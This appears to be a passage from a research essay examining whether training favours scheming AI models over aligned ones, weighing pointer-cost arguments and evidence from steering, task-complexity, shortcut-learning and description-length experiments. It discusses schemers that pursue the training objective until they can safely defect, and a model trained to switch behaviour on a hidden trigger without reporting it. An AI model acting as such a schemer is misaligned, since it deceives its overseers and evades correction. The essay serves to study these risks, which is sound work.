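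Another of their results bears on whether schemers need extra machinery. The researchers trained the model to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. It learned to switch even though they added the same vector every time. They have preliminary evidence that the vector works by changing which earlier words the model attends to. So if a network already represents the difference between two situations, behaving differently in them may require no more complexity than behaving the same way in both. But the switch worked only on inputs like those in training, and the model didn't learn to report that it had a trigger.

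### How few bits can change a model

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task given a model as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's weights. This is the conditional complexity K(G | W), with a task in place of the goal and the whole network in place of the world model. They can't compute it exactly, so they look for short programs containing compressed prompts, training examples or small sets of extra weights. The shortest one they find that reaches the score gives an upper bound on the task's complexity.

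Some of these programs are very short. The pretrained models tested solved at most 29.6% of a set of school maths problems, but a 4,358-bit program raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program made the smaller Olmo3-7B much better at translating English into French. The best performance at following instructions, however, required slightly over ten million bits.

The added complexity also depends on when we measure it. In models that had already gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because post-training included data for these tasks. Still, the ambiguity of "given the world model" matters for the simplicity argument, because following instructions may add a lot of complexity to a model that has only learned to predict text, but little later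 in training.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with eight billion parameters to 91% accuracy on the same kind of maths problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. That figure leaves out the rule that turns the 13 numbers into changes to the network, but it is surprisingly close to Carlsmith's fifty bits. The method worked only with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. When they trained the model to imitate examples instead, it needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. So the number of bits needed to redirect a model depends on the kind of training, even when the model and the task stay the same.

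These experiments make it plausible that pointers add little complexity. They are weaker evidence that all pointers add the same amount, because none of them compares a simple concept with a complex one as the target of a long-term goal. The behaviours they test, solving maths problems and avoiding risks, are not long-term goals.

If all pointers do add the same complexity, the simplest schemer is no simpler than the simplest aligned model, and the simplicity argument fails when it compares only the simplest goals. It can still work when it compares whole classes of goals. If 1,000 of a network's concepts would motivate scheming and only one would make it aligned, schemers are 1,000 times as likely, an advantage of about ten bits. This advantage doesn't depend on how strongly training favours simplicity, because all the goals are equally simple. But this is a pure counting argument, and it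 works only if training is about equally likely to pick each of these concepts.

### Does the schemer need a second pointer?

A schemer seems to need two pointers, one to its own goal and one to the training objective, which it has to pursue until it can safely stop. An aligned model needs only a pointer to the training objective, so it might seem simpler.

Hubinger replies with his distinction between computation and weights. He argues that the schemer can work out the training objective at run time, so it doesn't have to store the second pointer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a similar point in terms of compression, which is that "do whatever gets you the most power" might be the shortest description that produces good-looking behaviour in every training situation.

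An aligned model's weights might also contain only a goal like "do what the training process rewards", leaving the model to work out the details at run time as the schemer does. This goal looks about as short as "gold coins". However, a model with this goal might care about the reward itself, which would make it a different kind of model from one that cares about what the developers meant. To rule that out, the goal has to specify which of several closely related things it refers to, and this adds back the complexity of specifying the ground truth.

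Hubinger's case is strongest for a network whose world model contains perhaps little more than the laws of physics, and which derives everything else each time it runs. Such a network stores no concept of what its developers want, so an aligned model's goal would have to specify it in full, while a schemer could have a simple goal and derive the rest. But current language models don't seem to work this way. The research on concept directions finds that they already represent honesty and refusal, and deriving human society from physics would take vastly more computation than they perform. For models like these, Hubinger's reply removes the schemer's second pointer, but it doesn't show that the aligned model's only pointer adds much complexity.

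### Hydrogen, gold and salience

Carlsmith's "maximize hydrogen" example applies to pointer cost too, if hydrogen has the shortest address of any concept that would motivate scheming. Most stories about schemers predict something else, such as a model that wants "gold stuff" or wants to follow its curiosity for all time. Carlsmith adds that the hydrogen prediction fits especially badly with the analogy between training and evolution, because human goals are clearly related to reproductive fitness. (He grants that evolution may depend heavily on the path it takes.)

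The reply that goals prominent in training are simpler relies on *salience*. Salience may also affect which concepts seem simple to humans. Hydrogen doesn't strike us as an especially simple concept, but "threat" does, plausibly because threats mattered so much to our ancestors. Similarly, an efficient code gives shorter addresses to concepts the network uses more often. A concept it uses one time in a thousand gets an address of about 10 bits, and one it uses half the time gets 1 bit.

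This makes the predicted goals more believable, but it also reduces the schemer's advantage. What the developers want is relevant in almost every training episode, so it should have one of the shortest addresses. If that address takes 3 bits, a schemer's goal can be at most 3 bits simpler, and making it long-term could add those bits back. Carlsmith concludes more mildly that salience favours the developers' goal and reward, but that a schemer's goal could still win if it is both salient and simpler. He is right that salience doesn't settle the matter, but a defender of the simplicity argument who uses salience to explain why schemers would want gold has to count it when measuring the aligned goal's complexity too.

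### Networks without a goal slot

All of this assumes that a network has something like a slot for its goal, so that changing what the slot points to redirects everything else. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope doubt this, partly because of Millidge's point that an all-purpose planner is inefficient. They also describe a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The classifier looks like an inner goal of avoiding lawsuits. But if the system considers more and more plans, they expect it to find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. So even when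 a component looks like a goal slot, we may not be able to infer from it what the whole system will pursue.

Belrose and Pope prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that a network learns many habits triggered by different contexts, and that a "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour. Pointer cost would then not refer to anything definite, because nothing in the network would point to a goal. Carlsmith replies in the comments that goals do explain some behaviour. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he represents both that goal and how the flight serves it. He thinks it is enough if models are as goal-directed as people who plan this way, but agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a weaker sense.

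The steering experiments give Carlsmith some support, since a single vector can change both a model's choices and its description of itself, so some traits evidently have a central control. But caution is a tendency that affects many decisions without requiring the model to plan towards a distant outcome. A schemer's goal has to override the network's habits when a real opportunity comes up, even if no such opportunity came up in training. If the network has no general planner to do this, the schemer needs many new connections, while training can adjust the aligned model's habits one at a time. The lack of a goal slot would therefore probably make schemers more complex than aligned models.

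### Pointer cost and the four conditions

Pointer cost meets the first condition almost by definition, because it measures the goal's complexity given the world model. The remaining doubt is whether networks have goals that we can separate from everything else they have learned.

The evidence on the second condition, that training favours low values, is indirect. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning often produces a single vector towards an existing concept even when it could produce something more complicated, which suggests that training favours reusing concepts. We don't know whether training also favours a goal with a 7-bit pointer over one with a 14-bit pointer.

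The third condition requires a definition that doesn't depend on what training picks. The method of Vergara-Browne and colleagues satisfies it, because we can fix the programming language and measure how long a program must be to redirect a model. The database satisfies it only if we know how the network assigns addresses. If we say that a concept has a short address *because* training easily turns it into a goal, we are using Carlsmith's trivial simplicity again. We could instead measure how quickly a network learns to use a concept it already has.

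On the fourth condition, the differences in complexity are probably tens of bits when the world model already has the concept and little else resembles it. That is enough to decide the outcome under a strict simplicity prior if performance is exactly equal, but too little to matter if training responds only to spare capacity.

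## What shortcut experiments measure when they rank cues

Unlike the experiments on pointers, shortcut experiments compare simple features with complex ones, although the features are colours and shapes rather than goals. Scimeca and colleagues measure each cue's complexity in parameters and report that it closely matches the order in which networks adopt the cues. If this holds up, it is the kind of result a defender of the simplicity argument needs, because the measure would predict which of several equally good solutions training will produce.

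### Colour first, orientation last

Scimeca and colleagues' main experiments use DSprites, a set of images of simple figures on a black background. The figures vary in shape, scale, orientation and position, and the researchers added four colours, which gave them almost three million images. They used the diagonal design, in which any one cue is enough to predict the label. Four cues with three categories each give 81 possible combinations, and the training set contains only three of them.

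The researchers trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, repeating the experiments from ten random starting points. All three relied mostly on colour, with accuracy near 100% when the answers were graded by colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3% on every other cue, as the design predicts for a network that uses colour alone, so their results put colour first but don't rank the other cues. ResNet20 relied less exclusively on colour and also used scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, scale became the dominant cue and the rest kept their order.

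Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on UTKFace, a set of about 33,000 photographs of faces, with two categories each for age, gender and ethnicity. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, which the researchers interpret as another preference for colour, in this case skin colour. But no cue dominated, and the three cues together didn't explain why the networks were always right when the cues agreed. They suspect that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled, which a ranking of labelled cues can't include.

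### Basins and paths

Scimeca and colleagues looked at where solutions lie in parameter space to find out why networks prefer some cues. They first needed networks that use the less preferred cues. Diagonal training would rarely produce these, so they trained on the whole grid of cue combinations, labelled by a single cue. If that cue is orientation, a network can get a perfect score only by using orientation.

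They then shifted the weights of such a network in a random direction, retrained it for 50 passes through the data, and checked which cue it now used. A cue has a larger *basin of attraction* if it takes a larger shift to stop the network from returning to it. Colour had the largest basin, followed by shape, scale and orientation. The networks trained on faces didn't settle clearly on any cue after retraining, but the order was again ethnicity, gender, age.

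A third measurement used a curve through parameter space that connects two solutions and along which the network still classifies the ambiguous training images correctly. The network has to switch cues somewhere on this curve. When the curve connected a colour solution to an orientation solution, the network used colour along almost all of it.

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that solutions based on preferred cues are far more abundant. This may be true, but distances are a poor guide to abundance in a space with so many dimensions. If basins were balls in a space of 273,000 parameters, a basin with a 1% larger radius would have about 10^1,180 times the volume. If basins are irregular, the one with the larger measured radius could have less volume. Distances also partly depend on how the weights are scaled, because in a network with ReLU units we can double the weights going into a unit and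 halve those coming out without changing what the network computes. The researchers' estimates of curvature don't consistently match the networks' preferences either. On DSprites, the error rises more steeply around orientation solutions than around the others, as we would expect. But on faces it rises most steeply around gender solutions, although networks prefer gender to age.

Adoption and basin size also can't serve as measures of complexity, because they fail the third of the four conditions, that the measure can be defined independently of what training selects. Adoption records which cue training selects from a random starting point, and basin size measures how often training selects a cue when it starts near a known solution. The path measurement depends less on where training ends up, but it estimates how common a solution is, so it captures only trivial simplicity in Carlsmith's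 sense.

### Twelve hundred parameters for colour

The fourth measurement avoids most of this circularity. Scimeca and colleagues adopt a definition on which the Kolmogorov complexity of a cue is that of the simplest function that labels the training images correctly, apart from a small error δ:

K(cue) = min { K(f) : f labels the training images by this cue with error below δ }.

They can't compute K(f), so they use the number of parameters instead. They also can't search through all functions, so they consider only ResNet20s with different numbers of channels (the parallel filters in each layer). The "Kolmogorov complexity" they report for a cue is therefore the size of the smallest ResNet20 that memorises its labels with less than 1% error.

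| Cue | Parameters in the smallest network |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

No network they tried fully memorised orientation, so that figure is only a lower limit.

Despite its name, this measure counts parameters, like measures that rate a whole task by the size of the smallest network that can do it. It is a poor guide to program length. A program that detects orientation would probably be longer than one that averages colours, but it is unlikely to be more than 200 times as long. As with the smallest adders, the count also depends on what training can find. But the researchers measure each cue alone, so the count doesn't presuppose which cue a network relies on when all four are present.

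The parameter counts are only a rough measure of how large a network each cue needs. Scale takes about 3.8 times as many parameters as colour, and shape about 3.8 times as many as scale. Doubling the channels in every layer roughly quadruples a convolutional network's parameters, so the researchers seem to have doubled the width at each step. A ResNet20 that starts with a single channel has about 1,200 parameters, so the figure for colour may only show that the smallest possible network was large enough. Scale could then need anything from just over 1,200 parameters to 4,600, and shape anything from just over 4,600 to 17,600. Shape could therefore need only a few per cent more parameters than scale, or almost 15 times as many.

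The parameter counts and the basin measurements should explain the same preference, but they disagree about one pair of cues. The counts put scale before shape, as ResNet20's preferences do, while the basin measurements put shape before scale. Four cues are too few to settle which is right. Of the 24 ways to order four cues, four match a given order perfectly or with one swap of neighbours. A random order would agree with the parameter counts at least as well as the basins do one time in six, and would match them perfectly one time in 24. All the counts also come from one family of convolutional networks, and Scimeca and colleagues give none for the faces.

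To connect the counts with the preferences, the paper cites the bound on how often random parameters produce a function of a given complexity. That bound only sets a maximum, and the paper doesn't estimate its constants for the networks tested, so we can't use the counts to predict how strong the preference for colour should be. The result is suggestive, but we need other measures to find out whether the networks prefer colour because it takes few parameters or for some other reason.

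### Counting straight pieces

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses a measure of complexity that we can calculate before training. In the paper's artificial data, each cue is a single number. A *linear* cue is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates the classes. In a cue with k bands, the two classes alternate along the number line, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts. The complexity of a cue is the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone, which is one for a linear cue, four for a cue with five bands and six for a cue with seven.

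In one dataset, every example has a linear cue and 49 five-band cues, and each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly. To see which cues a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a cue's values among the examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the linear cue reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the others made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. Networks could learn the five-band cues well once the linear cue was removed. In another dataset, networks used the single five-band cue and ignored the seven-band ones.

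The same thing happened with images. The researchers placed a handwritten digit next to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either one was enough to predict the label. Four standard architectures used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could get 95.4% of the labels right from the photographs alone.

The networks relied on the linear cue even when it was less predictive than the seven-band cues. Shah and colleagues made it uninformative for 10% of the examples, so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the seven-band cues still predicted it perfectly. The networks got only about 95% of new examples right, even after an extensive search for better training settings.

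A learner that minimised total description length wouldn't do this. The linear cue is uninformative for 10% of examples, and each of their labels takes one bit, so using the cue adds an average of 0.1 bits per example. Over 10,000 examples this comes to 1,000 bits, probably far more than it takes to describe five extra cuts. The earlier calculation, in which a tiny loss of performance cancels a fifty-bit advantage, therefore holds for an ideal learner but may not hold for gradient descent. Still, Marty and colleagues found that networks on their benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the data increased, just as an optimal compressor would, so real training can apparently behave either way.

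The number of pieces isn't a good stand-in for program length either. If the bands are regular, the same line of code can describe five or seven of them, as with the remainders in the modular arithmetic experiment. The number of pieces is closer to a measure of frequency, because with more pieces, the label flips more often as the input changes. In a network with one hidden layer, it also roughly tracks how many parameters the network needs, since each extra bend in the function takes about one more unit.

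Even when a cue has a single piece, networks don't always rely on it. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) describes an experiment in which a network could use either a linear feature or a non-linear one. When the linear feature lay along an input direction that the architecture is sensitive to, the network always used it. As the researchers moved the linear feature towards less favourable directions, the network relied increasingly on the non-linear one, although neither feature had become simpler or more complex.

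### Availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that could make a network use a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature indicates the correct label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the paper's artificial data, two hidden features determine an input of 100 numbers. The researchers make a feature more available by *amplifying* it, which means multiplying it by a constant before mixing it into the input. They make it less available by *nesting* it, which means passing it through a random network whose effect the trained network has to undo.

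They compare each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Their *shortcut bias* is how much more the network relies on the more available feature than that classifier does, on a scale from −1 to 1. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. The bias increased with network depth and was greater with ReLU or tanh units than with linear ones.

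Hermann and colleagues also derive the trade-off mathematically for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, under simplifying assumptions. The network relies more on the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero. In their data, μ is 1.28 for a feature with 90% predictivity and 1.04 for one with 85%, so the network relies more on the less predictive feature once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. Amplification makes no difference in a linear network.

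Changing how much a feature is amplified can reverse the ranking of cues, even though amplification has almost nothing to do with complexity. Reading an amplified feature takes the same program with a different constant, the same number of parameters, and the same single linear piece.

The equivalent in images is size. Hermann and colleagues trained a convolutional network on pictures that each contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each object indicated the class. Both cues are colours, so they are about equally complex, but the network relied more on the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds, reducing the background's area or removing its colour made networks rely more on the bird. So Scimeca and colleagues' networks may have preferred colour partly because every pixel of a figure shows its colour, whereas orientation is only visible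 in how the pixels are arranged.

Availability meets the third condition as long as the experimenters build it into the data, but it is harder to measure in existing data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates availability with a mathematical approximation of how wide networks learn. It finds that the estimate rises when the shortcut predicts the label better, so the estimate partly measures predictivity. When there were several shortcuts, the estimate also failed to detect one that the network learned later than the others.

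### Slow cues and deep cues

Size can't explain every preference. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) use images in which each cue takes up 27 pixels. One cue is a pattern of dots, spread evenly or concentrated in the centre or the corners. The other is a code of three randomly placed symbols, each a plus sign or a cross. Wolnitza and Dellen define a cue's complexity as the number of training iterations a network needs to learn it. On average, fully connected networks needed 95 passes through the data to learn the pattern and 849 to learn the symbols.

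After training on images with both cues, a network got 96% of the labels right from the pattern alone but only 33% from the symbols alone, which is no better than guessing. When 23% of the training images had a misleading pattern, the network learned both cues, scoring 77% on the pattern and 85% on the symbols. In this experiment, unlike in Shah and colleagues', making the simple cue unreliable led the network to rely less on it and more on the reliable complex cue.

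Timing each cue alone keeps the claim "networks prefer the cue they learn faster" from being a tautology. But training time depends on the architecture and the optimiser as much as on the cue. A fully connected network has to learn to recognise a plus sign separately in every position, whereas a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position and might learn the symbols much sooner. Training time also leaves out how performance improves along the way, which code lengths based on learning curves take into account.

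Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measure how deep in a network a feature first becomes readable. An encrypted photograph contains as much information as the original, but a simple reader can't get at it. *V-information* counts only the information that a reader of limited ability can extract. Here the reader is a linear one, which takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations. For a feature z in a network with n layers, the complexity is

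K(z) = 1 − (1/n) × (the sum over layers of the V-information about z).

If a perfect readout scores 1, a feature that can be read from every layer has a complexity of 0, and one that can be read only from the last four of sixteen layers has a complexity of 0.75.

Fel and colleagues applied this to 10,000 features of ResNet50, a network trained on photographs. Features that respond to sky, grass or lines were simple, those for ears were complex, and those for whiskers and insect legs were the most complex. Complex features also tended to become readable later in training. The correlation was about 0.5, so training time and depth each account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

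By the end of training, the features with the most influence on the network's decisions were mostly simple. There was no such relationship after the first pass through the data. The most influential 1% of features became simpler as training went on, because the network learned to compute them in earlier layers. Some features may therefore be simple because the network relies on them, not the other way round. Premise 4 of the simplicity argument requires training to favour goals that are *already* simple, and a measurement on the finished network can't show that it does.

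V-information is also closer to a measure of speed than of program length. A one-line program can run for a million steps, and a feature computed that way would be very complex by this measure. A preference for features that take few steps to compute would therefore count against schemers, if they are as slow as Hubinger thinks.

### Rankings that depend on the network and the data

If complexity belonged to the cue alone, the ranking should be much the same for every network. Scimeca and colleagues found similar rankings across three architectures, but other experiments show larger differences. Teney and colleagues made networks switch from using colour to using digits by changing a constant in front of the activation function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design activation functions, and found that different designs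 led networks to use different features of the same images. On one dataset of house numbers, networks with equally complex functions differed in accuracy, so the new activation functions had changed something the complexity measure does not capture.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers with simple fully connected networks on *parity* cues. The input is a string of d bits, half of which matter, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among those bits is odd or even. A network has to learn which half matters, and specifying that half takes about 8 bits when d is 10 and about 10 bits when d is 12. Transformers that received new examples at every step learned the cue when d was 10 but failed when it was 12. So for a transformer with a limited training budget, a difference of two bits in description length can separate an easy cue from one that it doesn't learn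 at all.

Transformers handled cues that sometimes gave the wrong label better than the fully connected networks did, but the fully connected networks handled long cues better. This suggests that when a short, unreliable cue competes with a long, reliable one, which one a network relies on may depend on its architecture. When Paren put two cues into the same data, the architectures differed slightly in this direction. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so we can't attribute the differences to architecture alone.

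More data didn't always help. With 18 bits and a fixed number of training steps, the transformer got 75.7% of new examples right after training on 8,000 examples, but only 50.1% after training on 80,000. With ten times as many steps, it got 100% right on the larger set. The cue was equally complex each time, and only the amount of data and training changed.

The order of the training data also affects which cues networks use. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks relied on texture if it predicted the label reliably early in training, and relied on it less if it was visible but less predictive then. Later training on data with a reliable texture cue quickly erased this reduction.

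It is also hard to say in advance which cue should count as simple. Networks do not always learn low frequencies (patterns that change gradually across an image) first, although researchers often assume they do. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues trained networks on artificial images with four classes, one of which contained frequencies from a single band. The networks learned this class first in all four versions of the experiment, even when it had only the highest frequencies. The deciding factor was how clearly the band set the class apart from the others.

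The best-known cue ranking, in which networks trained on photographs rely more on texture than on shape, may partly be an artefact of the test. The test images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in clocks. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), the supposed textures also contain colours and pieces of outline, and they fill the background as well as the object. The usual score adds to the problem because, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) explains, it divides the number of answers that match the shape by the number that match either the shape or the texture. A network that matches the shape 6 times and the texture 4 times in 100 images gets a shape bias of 60%, although 90 of its answers matched neither. Scimeca and colleagues' grid is much better in this respect because they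 generated the figures and controlled every cue.

### From cues back to complexity

We can now sort these measures by the notions of complexity that the simplicity argument might use.

| Measure | Closest notion | Independent of what training picks? |
|---|---|---|
| Cue adoption | None, it is the preference we want to explain | No |
| Basin size | Prior probability, as modified by training | No |
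| Switch point on a path | Prior probability | Partly |
| Smallest ResNet20 | Parameter cost of the whole task | Mostly, since each cue is measured alone |
| Number of linear pieces | Frequency, or parameter cost in a small network | Yes |
| Amplification | None | Yes, if built into the data |
| Nesting | Depth of computation | Yes, if built into the data |
| Training time | None, it describes how training proceeds | Only of the choice between cues |
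| V-information | Depth of computation | No, if measured on the finished network |

None of these measures is program length, although Scimeca and colleagues use the term "Kolmogorov complexity". Paren expects the various definitions of simplicity to agree closely outside specially constructed examples. That is plausible for natural images, where colour is likely to be simpler than orientation by almost any measure. But if the measures agree, the success of one is no evidence that training responds to it rather than to another. We have to look at cases where they disagree, and in those cases amplification and the direction of a feature in the input can outweigh complexity.

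In all of these experiments, the network also learns the features from scratch. The 17,600 parameters for shape include everything a ResNet20 needs to recognise triangles and squares from pixels. A network that already recognised both shapes and colours would need only a pointer to either one.

Fel and colleagues' experiment hints at what happens then. All 10,000 of their features are directions in the same late layer, so the network's final step can use any of them through the same kind of weighted sum. From that layer, a feature for whiskers is no harder to use than one for sky. The trained network still relied more on the features that were simple to compute from the pixels. But it learned the features and the final step together, so we can't tell whether it would still have relied more on the simple features if all of them had been there from the start.

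## Complexity measured from how fast a network learns

To find out what a network prefers when it already has all the features, we need a measure that includes only what it still has to learn. One approach is to count the examples a network needs before it can use a cue and convert that number into bits. A network that learns a rule from a few examples needs little information to acquire it, however long the rule would be if written in Python.

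### Sending labels instead of weights

A two-part code includes a description of the network's weights, which can be very wasteful. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, give the example of a network with a million parameters. At 32 bits each, the parameters take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as sending all 50,000 labels of a standard set of photographs without a network.

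The results are much better with a *prequential code*, in which the sender never sends the weights. As before, the sender has the images and labels, while the receiver has only the images. The two agree in advance on an architecture, its random starting values and a training procedure. Then they proceed as follows.

1. The sender transmits the first few labels without using a network. If there are two labels, each one costs one bit.
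2. Sender and receiver train identical networks on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels. A label to which the network gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot.
4. Both retrain their networks on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label.

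The *prequential code length* is the total number of bits sent. If p_i is the network trained on the first i examples, then for n examples

L_preq = Σ −log₂ p_{i−1}(y_i | x_i), summed over i from 1 to n.

Once all the labels have been sent, the receiver can train exactly the same final network as the sender. For 60,000 handwritten digits, Blier and Ollivier needed 199,000 bits to send the labels without a network and 4,100 with a prequential code. Random labels don't compress at all, because memorising the labels already sent doesn't help a network predict the next one.

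Suppose we have 320 images, each with one of two labels. In one dataset only colour predicts the label, and in another only shape does. The table gives invented code lengths for each batch.

| Labels sent | Examples used for training | Colour: bits per label | Colour: bits for batch | Shape: bits per label | Shape: bits for batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
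| 21–40 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.9 | 18 |
| 41–80 | 40 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.6 | 24 |
| 81–160 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 16 |
| 161–320 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 21 | | 78 |

Both networks end up predicting perfectly, but the one that learns shape takes longer, which costs 57 extra bits.

### From the labels to the rule

In this example, all the bits went into learning the rule. If the labels were noisy, even the final network might need 0.1 bits for each one, or 32 bits for all 320. Those bits describe the noise, so we subtract them. What remains is an estimate of the final network's own description length:

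L(p_n) ≈ Σ [−log₂ p_{i−1}(y_i | x_i) + log₂ p_n(y_i | x_i)].

Each term is the *excess loss* on one example, which is how many more bits the network needed at that stage than it would after training. On a graph of loss against the number of examples, the sum is the area between the curve and its final level.

An ideal Bayesian learner that chooses among noiseless rules shows most clearly why this area is a description length. It predicts each label by weighting the rules that still fit by their prior probabilities. When we multiply the probabilities it gave the correct labels, everything cancels except the total prior probability of the rules that fit them all. A rule with a prior probability of 1/1,024 therefore takes ten bits to learn if no other rule fits. The total is the same whether one surprising label eliminates all the alternatives or ten labels each eliminate half of the remaining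 prior probability. If the learner has a simplicity prior, the number of bits needed to learn a rule is roughly the length of its shortest description.

Gradient descent isn't an ideal Bayesian learner, so the estimate is a heuristic for neural networks. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the estimate subtracts one code length from another, and that each may be longer than necessary, so the difference could be too large or too small. They compared it with a stricter method in which a network learns from data generated by a second network, and only the disagreement between the two networks adds to the code length. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger, although the two methods ranked similar datasets in much the same way. So we shouldn't compare these bits directly with the ten or 10,000 bits that Hubinger discusses.

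Yang and colleagues support the heuristic with a theorem. Under certain conditions, including a nearly perfect fit to the training data, the expected excess loss is at least as large as a description length for the trained weights. But this description length counts only the information in the weights about the labels beyond what the inputs already determine. It is zero when a cue determines every label, so the theorem doesn't help much with such cues.

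They also found a correlation of 0.92 between excess loss and the gap between training and test performance across 540 image classifiers. Some correlation is expected, because they calculate excess loss by adding up the network's losses on labels it hasn't seen yet and subtracting its final loss on the training data, which partly builds the gap into the measure.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

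Marty and colleagues tested whether one can predict which cue a network will use from how hard each cue is to learn. Their images show handwritten digits, and the network has three cues for deciding whether the digit is five or higher.

The first cue is the shape of the digit, which the researchers can make less reliable by flipping some of the labels. The second is colour. The images are split into two hidden groups. In the first, images labelled "low" are green and those labelled "high" are red, and in the second the colours are swapped. If three quarters of the images belong to the first group, colour alone gives the right answer 75% of the time.

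The third cue is a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge of the image. Each group has its own set of random patterns. A network that memorises them can identify an image's group and then predict the label from the colour without error.

To find the cost of each cue, the researchers trained networks on data in which they had shuffled everything else, so that only this cue predicted the label. The excess loss gave them a fixed cost L. They then measured ℓ, the average number of bits per label that the network needed on the original data. With N training examples, the total description length is

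L + N × ℓ.

They predicted that a network would rely on whichever cue made this total smallest. Their candidates included partly trained networks, because a crude version of the digit rule can have the smallest total before the full version does.

Separately, they trained new networks on the original data, with all the cues present, at many dataset sizes. They then shuffled one cue at a time in the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. The switching point was the dataset size at which shuffling one cue began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

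In the first scenario there was no watermark, colour matched the label 75% of the time and the digit always matched it. Networks used colour when they had little data and the digit when they had more. In the second scenario, the groups were equally large, so colour alone was useless. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels and gave each group 50 watermarks. Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then gave way to reliance on the watermark. In both scenarios the networks switched cues where the researchers had predicted, but they switched gradually, whereas an ideal compressor would switch abruptly.

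They then varied the number of watermarks and how reliable the colours and digits were. Across all these versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

This result is impressive, but it tests some parts of the theory better than others. Changing a cue's reliability mainly changes ℓ, and any theory that weighs accuracy against a roughly constant cost would predict the direction of the shift. The number of watermarks is a better test of the fixed cost, because we know without training any network that a longer list takes more bits to describe. A program that stores one group's patterns needs 32 bits per pattern, or 1,600 bits for fifty. The experiment also used only small fully connected networks, because estimating the costs requires training a new network from scratch at every dataset size.

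### How much data a costlier cue needs

We can calculate the switching point by setting the two totals equal. If cue B costs more to learn than cue A but predicts the labels better, B wins once the number of examples exceeds

N* = (L_B − L_A) / (ℓ_A − ℓ_B).

Suppose that the digit rule takes 2,000 more bits than the colour rule and predicts every label correctly. The amount of data it needs is those 2,000 bits divided by the gap in bits per example, which depends on how reliable colour is.

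| Colour is right | Bits per label using colour | Digit wins after |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 0.81 | about 2,500 examples |
| 95% | 0.29 | about 7,000 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 175,000 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

Making colour more reliable delays the switch, even though neither rule has become simpler or more complex.

The calculation may also explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept using a linear cue that was right 95% of the time when seven-band cues were always right. Describing seven bands in a program takes few extra bits. But if the networks would have needed thousands of examples to learn the bands, learning them could have added more bits than the better predictions saved. Shah and colleagues didn't measure how many bits the learning would have added.

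### When both solutions fit perfectly

The simplicity argument concerns the last row of the table, where the data term cancels, so a schemer and an aligned model can differ only in the fixed term.

We can learn less about this case from Marty and colleagues' experiment, because they were looking for switching points and this case has none. Their theory predicts that a network will always learn the solution that takes fewer bits in total, even if the difference is a single bit. The gradual switches they observed make this doubtful. Near a switching point, where the two totals are almost equal, the networks used both cues. They suggest that a hybrid of two cues can be the best solution there. A difference of a few bits might therefore not determine which solution a real network learns.

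Even a tiny difference in how well the two models fit the data could outweigh the fixed cost, just as it could outweigh the fifty-bit advantage in pointer cost.

### How the cost depends on the learner

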